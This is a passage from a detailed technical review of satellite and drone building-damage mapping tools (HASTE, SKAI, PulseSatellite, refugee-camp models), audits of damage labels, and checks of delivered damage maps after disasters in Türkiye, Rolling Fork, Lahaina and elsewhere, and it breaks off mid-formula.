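The margins include the rubble, but also so much open ground that the fraction falls. Whether the house counts as damaged therefore depends on the threshold. In Rolling Fork, any fraction above zero counted as damage. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) applied a 40% threshold to Microsoft's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. This house would fall below 40% at every margin.

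A margin helps most when all of a destroyed house's rubble has landed outside the outline. The fraction is then zero without a margin and 9% with a 10-metre margin. But an intact house 5 metres from a flattened one of the same size would score about 6%, because its margin covers half of the neighbour. The threshold would therefore have to lie between about 6% and 9% to catch the destroyed house in the first case without also catching the intact one.

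Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that HASTE's maps are prone to miss damaged buildings when rubble falls outside the building's outline. Ramachandran and colleagues found examples when they reviewed images of 50 health facilities in Türkiye. Six appeared completely destroyed, with substantial rubble, but at least one of the two maps they compared did not mark them as damaged.

### A classifier in the browser

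HASTE's second method trains no neural network. A pretrained one converts the scene into a grid of features, and the software averages the features that fall inside each footprint. Every building, large or small, ends up with a list of numbers of the same length, *x*. The analyst clicks on a few buildings to label them, and the browser fits a logistic regression, which gives each building a score *w·x* + *b*. Fitting minimises

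average of log(1 + e^(−*yᵢ*(*w·xᵢ* + *b*))) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²,

where *yᵢ* is +1 for a damaged building and −1 for an intact one, and λ is 0.01. A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of damage. It costs 0.13 if the building is damaged and 2.13 if it is intact.

The second term is the regularisation, which penalises large weights and is essential with so few labels. If the analyst has labelled 40 buildings and each has 1,024 features, some set of weights will almost always separate the two classes perfectly. Without the penalty, training would then keep increasing the weights to make the predictions ever more certain.

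The second method starts fitting a model once the analyst has labelled three buildings from at least two classes, and each new label updates the map within seconds. An ordinary laptop can score about 100,000 buildings a second. The analyst can therefore correct the model many times in the hour or two that the first method needs for one round. However, the second method cannot show damage between footprints.

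### The xBD experiment

Robinson and colleagues tested only the second method. They fitted a separate classifier for each xBD disaster, counting a building with any level of damage as damaged. For comparison, they fine-tuned a single ResNet-50 on images of buildings from all the disasters.

They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen damaged building a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table shows the average over the disasters for each share of training labels used.

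| Model | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 features (pretrained on satellite images) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| DINOv2 features (small version) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |
| MOSAIKS features (random filters, no pretraining) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | – |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 0.77 | – | – | – | 0.88 |

With 1% of the labels, which Robinson and colleagues put at a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best features scored 0.84 and the fine-tuned network scored 0.77. With 10% of the labels, the best features scored 0.91, higher than the 0.88 the network reached with all the labels.

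The training and test buildings came from different scenes of the same disasters, so the experiment measures how well labels from one part of a disaster area work in another part. This test suits HASTE, whose users label part of the new scene, but it is much easier than mapping a disaster absent from training. The scores therefore cannot be compared with those from tests on held-out disasters.

Other details also favour the method. The comparison changes two things at once, because the frozen features had a separate classifier for each disaster while a single ResNet-50 had to serve all of them. The labels were a random sample of the training buildings, whereas an analyst in a hurry may label a single neighbourhood. The platform uses MOSAIKS by default because it is fast and needs little computation. With 1% of the labels, MOSAIKS did worse than the fine-tuned network, so a user has to change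 the default to get the method's better results.

A model with a high ROC-AUC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of damaged and intact buildings follow two bell curves of equal width. At a ROC-AUC of 0.84, a threshold that finds 80% of the damaged buildings also flags 29% of the intact ones. If 5% of all buildings are damaged, only 13% of the flagged buildings would be damaged. At a ROC-AUC of 0.91, that share would rise to 22%.

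### SKAI

Google and the United Nations World Food Programme built a similar tool, SKAI. *Assessing Post-Disaster Damage from Satellite Imagery using Semi-Supervised Learning Techniques* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the original method. For each building, the software stacks matching crops, about 19 metres wide, from images taken before and after the disaster, and a network classifies the building as damaged or undamaged.

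The network trains on a few labelled buildings and many unlabelled ones. FixMatch, the better of the two training methods tested, makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image pair. One is only flipped, rotated or shifted, while the other also has stronger changes, such as altered contrast or blanked-out patches. If the network classifies the first copy with high confidence, that class becomes the training label for the second. The table gives the share of buildings classified correctly.

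| Event | FixMatch, 10 labels | FixMatch, 100 | FixMatch, 500 | Ordinary training, 500 | Ordinary training, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Santa Rosa wildfire, 2017 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| War in Aleppo, 2016 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Models trained on 500 labels score close to those trained on all labels, even though "all labels" means between 9,000 and 46,000 buildings. Ten labels are too few for Haiti, where the model scores 0.56, the same as calling every building undamaged. The test is again easy, because Lee and colleagues split each event's buildings at random into training and test sets. Damage was also common in their data, at 27% to 44% of buildings, which makes self-training less risky.

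SKAI has needed more labels in practice. In *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*, Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe how analysts at UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre, tested it on nine past emergencies. The most effective models needed at least 500 examples of each class, and some areas do not have that many damaged buildings. Where 5% of buildings are damaged, an analyst would have to inspect about 10,000 at random to find 500 damaged ones.

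SKAI shortens the search with a second model, which needs no labels from the new disaster:

1. One model outlines the buildings, unless a map already has them.
2. The label-free model produces a rough heat map of damage from the "after" image.
3. The software uses the heat map to pick a varied sample of buildings, and analysts label them by comparing the two images.
4. The main network trains on these labels and classifies all the other buildings.
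5. An analyst corrects the result before UNOSAT publishes it.

If the heat map leads analysts to streets where 40% of buildings are damaged, they find 500 damaged examples after inspecting 1,250 buildings instead of 10,000. But the label-free model may not recognise some kinds of damage, and the sample will then contain few examples of them. Sampling from the pale parts of the heat map as well as the dark ones reduces this risk. Across the nine emergencies, the tool let UNOSAT cover seven times the area on average and produce first findings in a sixth of the time.

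UNOSAT began using the tool in live emergencies in late 2025, according to UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab, which leads the project. Google has since supplied newer models that can be matched to the type of disaster. They give every building an initial damage score without local training, and labelling is now optional. SKAI has therefore moved partly back towards a general model, with local labels as a correction, while HASTE still trains a new model for every scene.

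HASTE requires no programming. The public version of SKAI requires a Linux computer, Python and a Google Cloud account, but United Nations agencies can now use SKAI through a graphical interface.

### Shelters and floods in PulseSatellite

*PulseSatellite* (Logar, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier tool from the same lab that was already based on retraining models on the spot. The tool organizes its models in a family tree. A general shelter detector can be the parent of a model for desert terrain, which can be the parent of a model for a single camp. An analyst facing a new camp starts from whichever model fits best.

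Counting the structures in a settlement by hand can take several days, because some settlements have tens of thousands. The general detector was trained on images of 12 settlements. For a new camp, an analyst corrects the detector's output on some tiles of the image, and the network retrains on those corrections. In independent tests, retraining raised the completion rate from 77.3% to 94.7%.

For floods, the tool used a U-Net that drew a map in minutes instead of hours. Its accuracy was above 90% on images from Bangladesh and Somalia, but that figure means little unless we know what share of the land was under water. Logar and colleagues do not compare the flood model's performance before and after retraining.

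### Dwellings in refugee camps

Local models suit refugee camps because shelters differ from camp to camp and global building maps often omit camps. Gao (2024), in *Leveraging Segment Anything Model in Identifying Buildings within Refugee Camps*, trained separate models for five camps, each with a large and a small set of labels. The small set for Dagahaley, in Kenya, covered roughly 570 by 310 metres.

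Gao compared six conventional networks with SAM-Adapter, which freezes most of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) but trains the part that draws the outlines and some small added layers. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true dwellings (intersection over union) for SAM-Adapter and FPN-MiT, which was generally the best of the six.

| Camp | SAM-Adapter, large → small set | FPN-MiT, large → small set | SAM without training |
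|---|---|---|---|
| Kutupalong, Bangladesh | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Nduta, Tanzania | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Dagahaley, Kenya | 0.62 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Djibo, Burkina Faso | 0.66 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Minawao, Cameroon | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.19 | 0.07 |

SAM is nearly useless in four of the five camps until it has local labels, but it then needs far fewer of them than the conventional network, FPN-MiT. The foundation model explains only part of this difference. FPN-MiT apparently did poorly largely because the dwellings were only a few pixels wide. When Gao enlarged the images fourfold before training on the small sets, its score rose from 0.30 to 0.56 in Dagahaley and from 0.28 to 0.56 in Djibo, though Minawao improved less, to 0.40 at best.

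A single model can also cover many camps over several years. *Mapping Reduced Accessibility to WASH Facilities in Rohingya Refugee Camps* (Ahn, Suh and colleagues, 2025) maps shelters in the 33 camps of Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, from images taken between 2017 and 2025, only some of which had labels. One network labels the unlabelled images. Because the shelters stand so close together that ordinary segmentation merges them, SAM then redraws those labels to follow individual shelters, and a second network trains on the result.

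| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully convolutional network, used in earlier camp studies | 65.2% | 79.1% | 71.5% |
| U-Net | 63.8% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| TENT (entropy minimisation) | 71.5% | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| Labels refined with SAM | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.4% |

The study aimed to measure living space, so the balance between precision and recall matters a great deal. The area a model predicts equals the true area times recall divided by precision. At the scores in the table, the refined method overstates shelter area by about 2% and the fully convolutional network by 21%, even though the gain in F1 is only 3 to 6 points.

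Ahn and colleagues found that living space per person fell from 8.52 square metres in 2020 to 7.33 in 2025. The 2020 figure comes from hand-drawn outlines and the 2025 figure from the model, so an error in the model would look like a change in the camps. If the model is as accurate on the 2025 images as it was on the test images, its 2% error is too small to explain the 14% fall. The older network would have given a 2025 figure of about 8.7, slightly above the 2020 figure.

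A global model can show, without any local labels, that a camp is growing. *TEMPO* (2025) maps building density and height worldwide, and its maps show new structures spreading around Camp Métché in eastern Chad, which opened in late 2023 for people fleeing the war in Sudan. The growth matches the known sites of the camps. Detecting a new settlement is much easier than outlining each tent, so an agency that needs a count still needs a local model.

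### The costs of local training

Labelling time grows with the number of scenes as well as the number of disasters. Covering a large area usually takes several satellite passes, which differ in angle, light and cloud, and HASTE trains a new network for each scene. The Venezuelan response used five scenes, so at one to two hours per round, one analyst would need five to ten hours to complete a single round for every scene. Where scenes overlapped, their models sometimes gave different predictions for the same building. Robinson and colleagues kept those differences in the map as a sign of uncertainty.

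An analyst's mistakes also matter more when there are few labels. If an analyst in Rolling Fork had wrongly marked five intact houses as damaged, those houses would have made up a tenth of the damaged examples. Checking the map against more labels from the same image may not expose such errors, since a second analyst is likely to misread the same roofs. In Rolling Fork, the map's precision was 0.96 against labels from the same image but 0.86 against a Red Cross ground survey.

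HASTE helps users judge how far to trust a damage total. An analyst labels a sample of buildings, and the software estimates the number of damaged buildings with a 95% confidence interval. If an analyst checked 250 of 1,347 buildings at random and found 40% damaged, the estimate would be about 540, give or take 74. The interval covers only the error from checking a sample instead of every building, so neither the estimate nor the margin accounts for damage that can't be seen from above.

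Both HASTE methods attach their results to building footprints, so errors in the footprints carry over into the damage map. In 13 of the 50 facilities that Ramachandran and colleagues reviewed, Microsoft's footprints had merged several buildings into one polygon. If a polygon covers four houses of equal size and one is flattened, the damaged fraction is 25%, so a map with a 40% threshold shows all four as intact. A house built after the footprints were made is missing from the damage map.

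A purely local model can't flag damage until the first labels exist, and responders know least about where to look before then. SKAI's heat map can guide them during that period because it needs no labels. Robinson and colleagues hope that vision-language models could do the same for HASTE. Their early attempt was 93% accurate without any training, but it only distinguished buildings from background, and they consider it an open question whether such models can reliably identify finer grades of damage.

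## Audits of the damage labels

A model's score measures how closely its output matches the labels, so it is only as informative as the labels. In emergency work, the reference is the damage level that an inspector assigns after examining a building on the ground. Manzini and colleagues identified 11 public datasets for training damage models on overhead images, including xBD and BRIGHT. People labeled all of them by looking at images, and none links its labels to inspections.

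Researchers who use these labels assume that the labels describe the buildings' actual damage. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini and colleagues tested part of this assumption without inspection records by checking whether people assign the same label to the same building in drone and satellite images.

### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

The audit covers 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites photographed after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian. Ian accounts for 90% of the buildings. The satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone flights. The researchers left out one set of drone images because the flooding looked substantially different in the matching satellite images.

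Both sets of labels use the same building footprints and the Joint Damage Scale. The drone labels came from the existing CRASAR-U-DROIDs dataset, and the satellite labels went through several stages:

1. A group of 83 annotators, recruited through two high schools, labelled every building in every satellite image. Each building appeared in about two images, which gave 33,434 labels.
2. A single reviewer checked each image tile. Reviewers rejected or edited 41% of the tiles.
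3. A committee of at least two of the researchers discussed every label, with all the satellite views of a building in front of them, and changed 24% of the labels.
4. A final inspection of the complete images changed another 0.8%.

Nobody saw the drone images or drone labels during this process. Most buildings had several satellite labels but only one drone label, so the researchers tried four ways of choosing which satellite view to compare with it.

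| Satellite view chosen | Buildings with different labels |
|---|---|
| One that matches the drone label, if there is one | 29% |
| The one closest in time to the drone flight | 32% |
| The one closest in time to the disaster | 33% |
| One that contradicts the drone label, if there is one | 36% |

The audit's main figure, 29.02% (about 4,590 buildings), is therefore the most lenient of the four. An agency with one recent satellite image should expect a figure closer to 32%.

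Annotators recorded less damage from satellite images than from drone images. The audit puts the under-reporting at 20.43% or more relative to the drone labels. This figure apparently describes the surplus of "no damage" labels, since the audit reports the same test result for both, so it does not mean that a fifth of the damaged buildings were missed. The gap was much wider for major damage, where the audit gives a shortfall of 120% to 133%. A shortfall above 100% makes sense only as a share of the satellite count, so the drone images must have produced about 2.2 to 2.3 times as many labels of major damage. The numbers of buildings labelled as destroyed differed by less than 5%.

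### What the statistical tests show

Manzini and colleagues used z-tests to compare the share of buildings at each damage level between the two sources. A z-test gives the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true shares were equal. That probability was below 1 in 10¹¹⁷ for "no damage" and above 30% for "destroyed", so the gap for "destroyed" would not be unusual.

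A chi-squared test compares all the levels at once. It adds up

(observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

over every level and both sources, where the expected counts are those the sources would have if they shared one mix of damage levels. Here too, chance was practically ruled out as an explanation.

Both tests treat the two sets of labels as separate samples, although both sets describe the same buildings. A paired test fits better because it uses only the buildings whose two labels differ. Suppose that, of 1,000 buildings, 200 are labelled damaged only from the drone images and 50 only from the satellite images. If neither source were more likely to produce a damage label, those 250 buildings would split roughly evenly, and a split of 200 to 50 would almost never happen by chance. An even split would give both sources the same total even though they disagreed about a quarter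 of the buildings. The similar totals for destroyed buildings therefore don't prove that the same buildings were labelled destroyed in both sources.

The probabilities in the audit are probably too small, because buildings on the same street often share a storm, an image and an annotator. This is unlikely to change the conclusion that the two sources differ, because the gap is so large and the audit covers so many buildings.

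None of these tests can identify the correct label. The drone images are about ten times sharper, which is a good reason to trust them more about roofs, but damage from flooding or storm surge may be invisible from above at any resolution. The two sets of labels have different mixes of damage levels, so at most one can match the true mix.

### Three sources of disagreement

The sensor's resolution limits the damage anyone can see. A one-metre-square hole in a roof covers about 1,100 pixels at 3 centimetres per pixel and 11 at 30 centimetres. The audit's results fit this explanation, because a flattened house is obvious in both images while the middle damage levels depend on small details. Higher resolution does not reveal all damage, however. Cioppa and colleagues point out that a view from directly above hides façades, where much of the evidence of partial damage is.

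Annotators also read the same image differently. Manzini and colleagues compared 16,261 pairs of satellite views of the same building and found different labels in 7.4% of them. They conclude that variation among satellite labels cannot explain a 29% disagreement. However, the committee had reviewed all the satellite views of each building together and could make their labels consistent, which weakens the comparison.

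*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that how annotators read the images matters more. It tracked how 74,128 building labels changed during review. Of the 187 annotators, 179 were school students. They had about seven minutes of instruction, then about 45 minutes of supervised work, and typically spent one to two seconds on each building outline.

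| Image source | First labels that the committee changed | Labels it changed after one reviewer's check |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Unknown (first labels not kept) | 7% |
| Crewed aircraft | 25% | 14% |
| Satellite | 37% | 21% |

When a reviewer corrected a label, the committee usually agreed. Most of the committee's other changes were to labels that the reviewer had left alone. Overall, the committee's final labels showed more damage than the students' labels for aircraft images and less for satellite images. These figures can't isolate the effect of image detail, because the disasters and annotators also differed between sources. The committee's labels are also judgments that nobody checked on the ground.

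The rates for students may not apply to xBD, which had different annotators. But after a basic check of all xBD's labels for obvious errors, experts reviewed only a random 4%. Reviewing a sample can show how common mistakes are, but it leaves most of them in the dataset.

*Building Damage Annotation on Post-Hurricane Satellite Imagery Based on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) warns that volunteers' labels could be wrong, but treats them as ground truth and ignores the available agreement scores to keep as many labels as possible. *Disaster mapping from satellites* (2021) describes volunteers who gave the same building different damage severities, and merges their answers into a consensus, which corrects one volunteer's mistake but not a misreading that the volunteers share.

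Some damage scales have a separate class for doubtful cases. Cioppa and colleagues note that the "possibly damaged" class in Copernicus maps reflects an analyst's uncertainty. Analysts may assign it to a building because there is debris nearby or the house next door is damaged. A model trained on such labels can learn from the labels themselves to judge a building by its surroundings.

The damage scale is the remaining source of disagreement. In xBD's published wording, minor damage includes "water surrounding structure" and major damage includes "surrounded by water/mud", so two careful annotators could rate the same flooded house differently while both following the rules. The audit's version of the scale uses "some water" for minor damage, which reduces the ambiguity only a little.

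A damage level means something different after a flood than after a tornado, because a structurally sound house standing in water can count as damaged. Once the water drains a few days later, the same house may be labeled undamaged, even if its floors and wiring are ruined. Guo and colleagues found that hiding the surroundings from a classifier lowered its macro F1 by 0.09 for floods and by 0.01 for other disasters. Using the same class names for floods and other hazards therefore introduces concept shift into the dataset.

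The audit used the same scale for both sources, so the scale's wording alone cannot explain why annotators saw less damage in the satellite images. But its vague boundaries give annotators more room to differ, and the audit cannot show how much of the 29% is due to the sensor and how much to the annotators.

### How label errors change a model's score

*Damage Estimation and Localization from Sparse Aerial Imagery* (2021) shows how the rule for assigning labels can change a classifier's scores. Three to five workers usually judged each aerial photograph in its dataset. When two votes were enough to label a photograph as showing damage, a classifier had a precision of 65% and a recall of 79%. With the classifier's training unchanged, requiring three votes for the test labels lowered precision to 38% and raised recall to 91%.

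Random label errors put a ceiling on measured accuracy. If there are two classes, a model's true accuracy is *a*, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes, then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The last term covers buildings where the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The gaps between models shrink from 5 points to 4, but on a large test set the models' order stays the same.

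Systematic errors can reverse it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 buildings are damaged, and that annotators using satellite images label 60 of those as intact because the damage is subtle. Both models below find 135 of the 140 obviously damaged buildings and wrongly flag 20 intact ones. Model A also finds 55 of the 60 subtle cases, while model B finds seven. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Recall, true damage | Precision, true damage | F1, true damage | Recall, satellite labels | Precision, satellite labels | F1, satellite labels |
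|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 0.93 | 96% | 64% | 0.77 |
| Model B | 71% | 88% | 0.78 | 96% | 83% | 0.89 |

Model A is much better at finding damage, but the test counts its 55 extra finds as false alarms. Training on the same satellite labels would make a model more like B, since it would penalise the model for every subtle case it flagged.

Published models often have much closer scores than A and B. The nine models Guo and colleagues tested had macro F1 scores between 0.786 and 0.822, so a small systematic error in the labels could reorder them. Manzini and colleagues question the value of even a 10% gain on image labels, because it is smaller than the 29% disagreement. A larger gain is not necessarily more trustworthy, though. Switching from A to B would raise the measured F1 by 12 points but make the map worse, and a two-point gain could be real if the label errors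 affected both models equally.

### Lake Charles after Hurricane Laura

Misread images can harm people even when no model is involved. After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, pandemic restrictions prevented many in-person inspections, so the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used drone images and "windshield" assessments, in which assessors judge a house from a passing car. According to the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), the lack of close inspection led to errors, and too many properties were classed as substantially damaged.

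The "substantially damaged" label has legal consequences. FEMA told Louisiana homeowners that a building with this label may need to be elevated, relocated or demolished, although owners can appeal. In Lake Charles, errors in the windshield assessments left repairable houses slated for demolition. Owners who rebuilt also lost an exemption for older houses and had to meet elevation requirements more than 50% higher. City officials eventually brought in local engineers to reassess the houses and reverse the errors, but the process left damaged houses exposed to later storms for longer.

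Manzini and colleagues cite this case as one in which mislabelled drone images caused the demolition of repairable houses. The National Academies are more cautious. They do not state how many houses, if any, were demolished before the reassessment, and they blame both the drone images and the windshield assessments. Local officials did say in *Lessons Learned* (2024), a later chapter of the same study, that they intended to eliminate virtual inspections, which supports the audit's point about lost trust.

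The errors in Lake Charles were also the opposite of what the audit might suggest, since satellite labels in the audit understated damage compared with drone labels. Sharper images can show more damage, but they don't guarantee that it is judged correctly.

### Recommendations and the case for image labels

The audit makes four recommendations:

- Test a model against labels that suit its intended use, and tell decision-makers what that use is.
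- Design the model and the people who use it as one system, including how they receive its output and act on it.
- Calibrate the output to the disagreement between views, instead of giving each building a single label from a single image.
- Warn decision-makers that labels from aerial images may differ from inspections on the ground.

The follow-up study also recommends that dataset builders adapt the labelling instructions to each image source, have a committee settle labels instead of relying on one reviewer, and devote more of the review effort to coarser images.

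Calibration would change current maps the most. A map might give a building with no visible damage in a satellite image a probability for each damage level, based on how often drone images or inspections had found more damage than the satellite image showed. The wording of a class can also help. The lowest level on the international scale for emergency mapping is "no visible damage", which is a weaker claim than xBD's "no damage".

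Image labels remain common because annotators can label thousands of buildings from published images, while privacy rules and limits on sharing between agencies often keep inspection records from researchers. The audit covered 19 times as many buildings as the largest earlier comparison with inspections.

Image labels can also be better for training. Manzini and colleagues warn that a satellite model trained on drone labels would tend to report more damage than its images can support. A sensible compromise is to train on labels made from the same kind of image the model will use, and to choose the test labels by the map's purpose. Analysts' labels are a fair test for a tool meant to speed up their work, but a tool that helps decide whether to demolish a house needs testing against inspections.

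Such a test requires a way to translate between damage scales, because inspectors use different scales from the one designed for overhead images. Manzini and colleagues note that the relationship between these scales is undefined, and they plan to work out a mapping and compare image labels directly with inspections.

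## Delivered damage maps checked after real disasters

Researchers can check a damage map delivered to responders against field inspections or against an expert's second look at the same image. Like benchmark labels, an image check misses damage that isn't visible from above. Most accuracy figures for delivered maps still come from image checks, which require no fieldwork.

### Health facilities in Türkiye

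After the earthquakes of February 2023, Microsoft and Google each mapped damage in southern Türkiye with models given local labels. Ramachandran and colleagues tested whether health planners could use either map to identify damaged facilities. They looked up 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun. Microsoft's map flagged 51 of the 492 facilities (10.4%) and Google's flagged 21 (4.3%).

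To compare the maps with each other, they used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two unrelated maps with these flagging rates would agree on about 86% of the facilities, because both leave most of them unflagged. The published kappa of 0.32, conventionally called fair, implies that the real maps agreed on about 91%. By the same arithmetic, at least one map flagged 59 facilities, but both flagged only about 13 of them.

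Kappa was 0.36 in Antakya (the most damaged of the three cities), 0.26 in Kahramanmaraş and 0.05 in İskenderun. It was zero for dialysis centres because Microsoft's map flagged none of them, so its agreement with any other map could be no better than chance.

Accuracy figures exist only for the hospitals and dialysis centres, because there were no reliable damage records for pharmacies. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

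| Facilities | Evidence of true damage | Damaged | Found by Microsoft's map | Found by Google's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hospitals | Image check: two staff members read satellite images | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 dialysis centres | Field data from the Turkish Nephrological Institute | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All 38 | Mixed | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Both maps therefore had a sensitivity of 42.9%. With only seven damaged facilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 82%, so the study is too small to show whether the maps are good at detecting damage or nearly useless. Specificity was 93.5% for Microsoft (29 of 31 undamaged facilities left unflagged) and 96.8% for Google (30 of 31). Overall, Microsoft's map was right for 32 of the 38 facilities and Google's for 33, while calling every facility undamaged would have been right for 31.

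Ramachandran and colleagues plausibly attribute the better results for hospitals to their size and their distance from other buildings. The difference may also reflect how the maps were checked, since the hospital results were compared with people's readings of overhead imagery and the dialysis centre results with reports from the ground. Of the four dialysis centres reported damaged on the ground, one map found none and the other found one. Robinson and colleagues' HASTE report describes the study as validation against ground truth, which is accurate only for the dialysis centres.

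The researchers also examined images of 50 facilities to find the causes of the errors. Besides the merged footprints and unrecognised rubble described earlier, they found inaccurate map coordinates for four facilities. Google's map represents each building by a point, and in eight cases a large building had several points. Damage to one wing could then make a whole hospital count as damaged. They judged that the damage itself was misclassified in 11 of the 50 cases.

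Some of the misses may come from how the researchers used the maps. They chose the 40% damage threshold for Microsoft's map as a reasonable first estimate, and a lower one might have caught more damaged facilities but also raised more false alarms. They also excluded locations where they could not identify a facility in the image, which could have removed some facilities that the earthquake had flattened.

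### Averaging over neighbourhoods

Ramachandran and colleagues then divided the cities into cells of 0.125 square kilometres, nearly 400 metres across, and calculated the share of damaged buildings in each. They classed a facility as probably damaged if its cell was among the 25% with the highest share.

| | Microsoft, single buildings | Microsoft, cells | Google, single buildings | Google, cells |
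|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged facilities found (of 7) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Undamaged facilities flagged (of 31) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Averaging made the results less sensitive to misplaced outlines, and kappa rose slightly, to 0.38. Microsoft's map found two more damaged buildings but produced two more false alarms, which a health agency might accept, while Google's found one more and produced four more false alarms. All these differences involve only a few buildings.

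A cell average estimates the chance that a clinic stands in a badly hit neighbourhood, so it will miss an isolated collapse on an intact street. The average also depends on which list of buildings is used, and the same cells contained an average of 36 buildings in Microsoft's data and 98 in Google's. Finding the right neighbourhood matters more than finding the right building for the uses Ramachandran and colleagues suggest, which are placing temporary clinics and deciding where inspectors should go first.

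Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Urban Building Damage of 2023 Kahramanmaras, Turkey Earthquake Sequence*, also compared Microsoft's Turkish map with changes in Sentinel-1 radar images. They matched 65 of the 97 buildings that Microsoft had flagged in four sample areas. They call this 67% accuracy, but it only measures agreement between two maps and leaves out buildings that only the radar flagged. Their damage ratios for whole cities were two to three times Microsoft's, for example 18.9% against 7.3% in Nurdağı. However, they divided damaged area by urban area, while Microsoft classified individual buildings as damaged or undamaged, so the gap does not measure error. The radar method also picked up cars that had moved in car parks.

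### The Rolling Fork field check

Rolling Fork, Mississippi, provides the best field check of a delivered map. After the March 2023 tornado, Red Cross workers visited 909 addresses and graded the buildings on a US Federal Emergency Management Agency damage scale. Robinson and colleagues converted the addresses to coordinates and matched each one to the nearest building footprint within 20 metres, which left 830 points. They counted "major damage" and "destroyed" as damaged, and everything milder as undamaged. By this definition, the map had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.80.

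Counting only destroyed buildings as damaged gave a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.90. If both pairs of figures use the same threshold on the map, they can be used to estimate how well it detected major damage. Of every 1,000 flagged buildings, 862 had major damage or worse and 840 were destroyed, so only 22 had major damage. The recall figures imply that about 1,076 buildings had major damage or worse, of which 933 were destroyed and 143 had major damage. The map found about 90% of the destroyed buildings but only about 15% (22 of 143) of those with major damage. That may be good enough for a search team, but it would badly mislead an agency estimating how many families need repairs.

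The image check on 250 random footprints had given a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.74. What inspectors can see from the ground explains at most part of the difference between the two checks, because they also defined damage differently. The image check counted any building that looked damaged, while the field check counted minor damage as undamaged. Flagging a house with a few missing roof panels is therefore correct in the first check and a false alarm in the second. Leaving out minor damage also makes high recall easier to achieve. Some addresses may have been matched to the house next door, which would make the map look less accurate than it was.

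### Checks against the image

HASTE and the tools that preceded it have supported 31 responses since early 2023. Rolling Fork is the only one for which Robinson and colleagues report a field check of their own. Elsewhere, their figures measure agreement with an expert's reading of the image. The last column of the table gives the number of buildings damaged according to each check for every 100 flagged on the map, calculated as precision divided by recall, times 100.

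| Map | Type of check | Precision | Recall | Damaged per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork tornado, 2023 | Field | 86% | 80% | 108 |
| Rolling Fork tornado, 2023 | Image | 96% | 74% | 130 |
| Lahaina wildfire, 2023 | Image | 96% | 99% | 97 |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, 2025 | Image | 82% | 96% | 85 |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, 2025 | Image | 71% | 86% | 83 |
| Hurricane Melissa, St. Elizabeth, 2025 (aerial images) | Image | 91% | 76% | 120 |
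| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, February 2026 | Image | 79% | 97% | 81 |
| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, March 2026 | Image | 87% | 83% | 105 |

The Lahaina map was the most accurate and one of the fastest. Satellite images of the Hawaiian town became available at 9 a.m. Pacific time, and the lab delivered its assessment by 1 p.m. It identified 1,700 damaged buildings, at least 1,200 of them destroyed. Fire tends to leave a house either standing or completely burnt, so an image check is probably more accurate after a fire than after a hurricane.

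The raw count of flagged buildings overstates damage in some places and understates it in others, even within one storm. For every 100 flagged buildings, there were about 85 damaged ones in Black River and 120 in St. Elizabeth, where the images came from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's aerial survey. Comparing the two raw counts would therefore make Black River seem harder hit, relative to St. Elizabeth, than it was. The Melissa maps covered about 2,300 square kilometres in all. Black River is a town in the parish of St. Elizabeth, so the published totals may overlap and should not be added together.

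### From a sample to a damage total

A small random sample can correct a damage map's raw count of damaged buildings. In a hypothetical example, a map flags 2,000 of a town's 10,000 buildings as damaged, and an analyst checks 400 buildings chosen at random.

| | Damaged on checking | Intact on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the map | 68 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 303 |

The analyst finds 85 damaged buildings, or 21.25% of the sample, so the estimate for the town is 2,125. If *N* is the number of buildings in the town, *n* the number checked and *p* the damaged share of the sample, the 95% margin of error is

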